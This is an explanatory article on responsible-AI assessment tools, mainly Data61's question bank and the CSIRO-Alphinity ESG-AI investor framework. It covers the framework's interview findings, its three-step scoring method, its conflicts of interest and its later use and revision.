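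Xia, Lu, Zhu and Xing defined testing as running a model or system on selected cases, including hostile ones, to see whether it behaves as expected. An assessor can use the question bank to find out whether a team has done such tests, but not as a substitute for them. The four researchers also defined risk assessment as judging both the likelihood and the consequences of harmful events. The 2023 bank covers only part of this, since it helps an assessor find a risk but the assessor must still judge its likelihood and consequences.

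*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), from outside Lee's group, covers more of that second task. Assessors using its workbook describe how a particular harm could happen, estimate its severity and likelihood, and write down their assumptions, calculations and doubts. The results include a table of scenarios by severity and likelihood, and a log of the reasoning. The estimates are still judgements, but other people can challenge them and later compare them with events, so they are much easier to prove wrong than a "yes" in a questionnaire.

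Questions nevertheless have a clear advantage over tests because assessors can use them before there is anything to test. The eight projects of 2023 were at an early stage, when a design is still easy to change. Finding out then that nobody has planned for explanations or appeals is useful, even if the assessor cannot quantify the problem.

The evidence so far supports using the question bank to notice risks, but does not show that it reduces them or leads to less harm. The 2023 paper does not report whether the eight teams changed their plans after the interviews or whether their systems later caused fewer problems. To find out whether the bank reduces harm, researchers would need to follow projects that used it and similar projects that did not through to deployment and compare the incidents, but no such study is on record.

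Independent trials with users would be an easier start. *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity* (2025) reports that Sipos and others tested the older bank by Liao and others with art historians using an AI image search system, and proposed 11 new questions as a result. Lee's bank has no comparable independent trial on record.

Its influence is easier to document. *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity* cites both the 2023 and 2024 versions as earlier work and applies the same format to inclusivity, for which its authors knew of no existing bank. The inclusivity bank belongs to Data61's AI Diversity and Inclusion team and has 253 questions on whether AI systems include and serve diverse people. CSIRO (2026) released a sample of 25 of them in February 2026. Despite the similar name, this bank is not a new edition of Lee's 245 questions. The investor framework by CSIRO and Alphinity brought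 Lee's questions, which were for people who build AI, to people deciding whether to invest in a company that uses it.

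## The framework for investors

Shareholders usually cannot inspect a company's AI systems, so they have to judge them from what the company publishes and what its managers will tell them. Between February 2023 and April 2024, Data61 and Alphinity built a framework for making that judgement. Alphinity is a Sydney fund manager with 21 full-time staff and A$30 billion under management at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Responsible Investment Report* (2026).

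The framework builds on environmental, social and governance (ESG) analysis, which investors do partly because pollution, a strike or a careless board can cost shareholders money. The analysis also covers opportunities, such as a product that cuts emissions. AI affects many topics that ESG analysts already follow. For example, a bank's lending model may discriminate, and data centres use a lot of energy and water. But Perera, Lee and colleagues pointed out in *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG* (2024) that the main ESG reporting standards had no specific guidance on AI risks.

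To fill the gap, Alphinity and CSIRO matched Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles with 12 ESG topics. Three are environmental (such as greenhouse gas emissions), six are social (such as human rights and data privacy) and three concern governance (such as the board). The match is imperfect because the principles are about harm to people and the environment, while an investor also wants to know whether the harm will affect the company's results. A biased hiring tool may harm applicants and also hurt the company's results, because rejected applicants can sue. If the people harmed have no way to complain, the harm may never affect the company's results, and an investor who considers only financial risk could overlook it.

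The two organisations first discussed sustainable technology in early 2022 and started the project in February 2023. They released their report in April 2024. Brookes (2024) covered it on 29 April in *Investor framework bridges AI ethics and ESG*, although Alphinity has since dated the report to May. Two academic papers followed, both by the same six people from Data61 and two from Alphinity. In *Integrating ESG and AI*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) presented the framework and argued that combining the two subjects reduces risk and creates long-term value. Perera was first author of the other paper, which used the project's interviews to advise companies.

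### What 28 companies told the team

The team invited more than 100 companies, mostly through its own networks, and 28 agreed to an interview. About a third of those invited declined, and presumably more than a third never replied. Companies that declined often said that their responsible AI work was immature or that they were worried about market sensitivity. The sample therefore probably makes listed companies look better prepared than they are.

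Seventeen of the 28 were Australian. Seven were in finance and six in information technology, and the other 15 came from six further sectors. Before each interview the team read the company's website, annual reports and press coverage, then adapted its questions. It asked:

- how the business used AI and how that might change within five years
- whether it had a responsible AI policy, and how it put the policy into effect
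- whether anyone on the board or in senior management had relevant expertise
- which metrics it used to track responsible AI

Two ESG specialists led each one-hour conversation with two to five company representatives, usually with one to three researchers present. To protect sensitive information, the team took notes but made no recordings, so nobody can check the notes against what the companies said. The researchers and the investors analysed the notes separately, then met to resolve their differences. They sorted the answers under the framework's four governance headings, so the fit between the findings and the framework is not independent support for it.

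The team did desk research on 25 more companies, 19 global and 6 Australian. Alphinity and CSIRO published the main results as percentages, and the counts below are calculated from those. The interview counts are approximate.

| Finding | Share | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed companies with an internal responsible AI policy | 40% | 11 of 28 |
| Interviewed companies that had made their policy public | 10% | 3 of 28 |
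| Interviewed companies that were starting or had an AI strategy | 62% | 17 of 28 |
| Interviewed companies with technology expertise on the board, or working to build it | 42% | 12 of 28 |
| Desk-research companies that had recently announced an AI initiative | 100% | 25 of 25 |
| Desk-research companies that called AI a key opportunity in recent annual reports | 52% | 13 of 25 |

No whole number of companies out of 28 gives 62%, so some percentages may rest on a smaller group.

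About eight of the 11 companies with a policy had kept it private. Investors who read only public documents would have missed most of the policies, so they have good reason to talk to companies directly. In a larger, separate sample, the World Benchmarking Alliance similarly found that only 19 of 200 companies had announced AI principles. But a policy alone proves little. The team repeatedly met companies that had a framework but showed little evidence of using it, though it did not say how many.

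CSIRO's interim brochure, *Introducing an ESG-AI investor framework* (2023), conflicts with the final figures by reporting that 39% of interviewed companies had a public policy. Eleven out of 28 is 39%, so CSIRO probably counted internal policies as public ones. The brochure also refers to 30 interviews, but its breakdown by sector fits 28 companies. The final figures are safer to cite.

The remaining findings have no counts. Companies most often named data privacy and cybersecurity as the ESG issues that mattered for AI, and none raised human rights or modern slavery as a concern. Many had not considered the risks of AI bought from suppliers. Boards received reports on AI irregularly, unlike reports on climate or safety. Companies also insisted that AI would assist workers without replacing them, though a company planning to replace workers would probably say the same.

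The least well supported finding is that a strong ESG record indicates good management of AI. Perera and colleagues wrote that a strong record "correlates" with confidence in a company's management of AI, but they did not report a correlation. The link is plausible because a board that handles privacy well already has people and routines it can use for AI. But companies with strong ESG records are also practised at answering ESG specialists' questions. The framework does not depend on this finding, because investors using it examine a company's AI governance directly.

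### One company through three steps

Investors can use the framework's three steps together or separately. Alphinity and CSIRO illustrated all three with an unnamed Australian consumer company. The company already used AI for its supply chain, floor design, stock management and an internal chatbot, and was exploring it for marketing and customer service.

Step 1 identifies which uses of AI matter. A spreadsheet lists 27 uses across nine sectors and rates each on three factors:

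- Regulatory risk, in categories adapted from the EU AI Act. Credit scoring is high risk and a spam filter is low risk. The team added a category for uses whose risk is still undetermined.
- Environmental and social impacts, both good and bad, on nine of the 12 ESG topics. The three governance topics depend on the company, so they come later.
- Scope, meaning whether the effects would stay within one industry or spread more widely.

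The investor combines these into a high, medium or low rating. In the example, the investor reads the company's annual report and recent statements and finds two uses that matter, supply chain tracing and the AI offered to customers. The investor sets aside the chatbot, floor design and stock management. Both selected uses have medium regulatory risk and industry-wide scope. Supply chain tracing has high environmental and social impacts and the customer offering has medium ones, but both are rated medium overall.

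This is a quick way to screen many companies, but it reveals little about how carefully any of them uses AI. Two banks with the same kind of lending model start with the same rating, even if only one has checked its model for bias.

In Step 2, the investor examines the company's governance using ten indicators. They can judge some from public documents and usually need a short call with the company's investor relations staff for the rest.

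| Category | What the investor looks for | Example company |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | The board or a committee is responsible for responsible AI and receives a report at least once a year | Yes |
| Board oversight | At least one director has strong technology experience | Yes |
| Commitment | The company has published a responsible AI policy | No |
| Commitment | Sensitive uses, such as facial recognition, need extra approval | Yes |
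| Commitment | The policy has clear targets, such as the share of staff trained | No |
| Implementation | A person or team oversees responsible AI | Yes |
| Implementation | A programme teaches employees about AI and its ethical risks | No |
| Implementation | The policy is part of existing processes, such as risk management and procurement | Yes |
| Implementation | The company tracks AI incidents and reports them internally | No |
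| Metrics | The company reports responsible AI metrics publicly | No |

Each "yes" earns one point. A score of 0 to 3 is weak, 4 to 7 moderate and 8 to 10 strong, so the example company's 5 is moderate. The score is easy to calculate and compare, but it gives every indicator the same weight. A company could score 8, or "strong", without tracking incidents or publishing metrics, and so have no systematic record of its AI's failures. The score also partly measures openness, so a careful company that publishes nothing loses points. This suits a framework meant to encourage disclosure but makes the score a less reliable guide to risk.

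Step 3 is a detailed assessment against the eight ethics principles. It has one main question for each principle, 42 sub-questions and 43 suggested metrics, drawn largely from Data61's question bank and metrics catalogue. The questions now concern a whole company more than a single system. Under fairness, for example, investors ask whether the company has safeguards against bias in its data and whether the team that builds its AI is diverse. Investors can filter the questions by ESG topic, by type of AI system, or by whether the company develops or buys AI. They score each sub-question from 0 to 5 and grade each principle as unacceptable, weak, acceptable or strong.

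This takes much longer than the earlier steps, so Alphinity and CSIRO recommended it for companies that invest heavily in AI and have uses that matter. In the example, the investor goes ahead because of the two medium-risk uses, the moderate governance score and a worry that AI in customer service could damage the company's reputation. After a call with the company's responsible AI officer, the investor grades four principles:

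- Wellbeing is weak, because the company has not assessed the environmental or social impact of its AI.
- Human-centred values are "moderate". The policy keeps a human involved in decisions, but the company's modern slavery statement does not cover AI.
- Privacy and security are weak. Policies exist, but there is little evidence of regular audits.
- Accountability is acceptable. Roles are clear, but the company does not mention keeping records that would let anyone trace what its systems did.

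The example uses "moderate", which is not one of the four grades. The company also loses a point in step 2 for failing to track AI incidents, but gets credit in step 3 for a risk management system that deals with serious incidents. Both can be true if the system covers only the worst cases, but an investor would need to ask whether it does.

The suggested metrics need to be interpreted with similar care. One of them, the number of complaints about AI, may rise because a system has become worse or because the company has made complaining easier.

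The assessment ends with requests that the company publish a responsible AI policy, assess the social impact of the two uses, train employees, and disclose more about privacy audits and compliance. It does not produce a share price estimate or a decision to buy or sell. The framework therefore mainly helps investors prepare for conversations with management, and they still have to decide how much the answers should affect an investment.

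### A partner with an interest

Perera and colleagues acknowledged that about 60% of the companies they interviewed were Australian, so the findings may not hold elsewhere, and that they had not checked the answers against the companies' actual practices. They planned to include more regions and study practices in depth, but no such follow-up is on record.

Alphinity's part in the work makes the unchecked answers a bigger problem, because managers have an obvious reason to sound competent to interviewers who might buy or sell their company's shares. The published case studies are almost entirely favourable, and the companies consented to their use. One reports a "remarkable" 46% productivity improvement at Westpac in tests of generative AI, without giving the sample size or saying how the bank measured productivity.

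Alphinity also benefits if investors believe that ESG analysis works for AI, because it sells funds partly on the quality of its own ESG analysis. In 2025 it held shares in Wesfarmers, Commonwealth Bank and Westpac, all of which the 2024 report praised. Data61's researchers analysed the interview notes separately, which was a useful safeguard against bias, but Alphinity's staff then helped to settle the findings and co-wrote both papers. Working with Alphinity gave the researchers access to companies and taught them what investors could realistically find out.

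No published study has tested whether the scores predict anything. In December 2023 CSIRO planned to assess companies in one or two sectors before the final report, but the report contains only the single unnamed example. Researchers could first have several analysts score the same companies separately and see whether they agree. The next step, as with the question bank, would be to compare the scores with later incidents, allowing for company size, since large companies probably have both more policies and more incidents. Testing the claim by Lee and colleagues about long-term value would require a similar comparison with financial results.

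### Use and revision since 2024

CSIRO offers the report free and provides the templates to anyone who fills in an online form. Zhu told Brookes that investors could choose the parts that suited their existing ESG analysis. Altiorem's *AI and ESG* summarises an introductory guide for ESG practitioners that draws on the framework, which suggests some outside interest. But nearly all the evidence of the framework's use comes from Alphinity, and no other fund manager is on record as using it.

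Alphinity reported more than 30 meetings and presentations about the project in 2024, and by then had built the framework into its own ESG process. Its analysts rate how much an issue matters to a company, from 1 (high opportunity) to 5 (high threat), and how well the company manages it, from 1 (lagging) to 3 (leading). They also give the company an overall risk level from 1 to 4, and Alphinity will not hold shares in a company at level 4. Meta was at level 3 in 2025, so Alphinity monitored it more closely and considered the risk when deciding how many shares to hold. Responsible AI was one of seven issues listed for Meta, so it is impossible to tell how much the framework contributed to the decision.

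Alphinity revised the framework in 2025, after finding that it did not adequately cover the supply chain behind AI. The new part covers chip making, data centres and cloud services, including their energy and water use, treatment of workers and use of conflict minerals. Alphinity drew on a research trip to Korea, Taiwan and China, 23 further company engagements, and a review of the climate records of Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Google. It also added a governance indicator on whether a company applies its AI commitments when it buys from suppliers, which addresses a weakness identified during the 2023 interviews. Alphinity describes the revision as its own work, and there is no record of whether Lee or Data61 took part.

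The framework may also have influenced some companies. Alphinity's *One Year On*, a July 2025 article, reports that Medibank, an Australian health insurer, had used it to benchmark its own practices and that MercadoLibre, a Latin American online retailer, had found it helpful. In 2026 Alphinity called it a "milestone" that Medibank had since set up a working group to review each use of AI. Medibank had other reasons to be careful, including a major data breach in 2022, and no explanation of the decision from the company is on record.

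Disclosure has changed less. In July 2025 Alphinity still described Commonwealth Bank as one of the few Australian companies with a public position on responsible AI, and found that reporting of the metrics in step 3 was at an early stage. Medibank was considering whether to publish a policy at the time, and Alphinity reported in May 2026 that the company had not yet decided.
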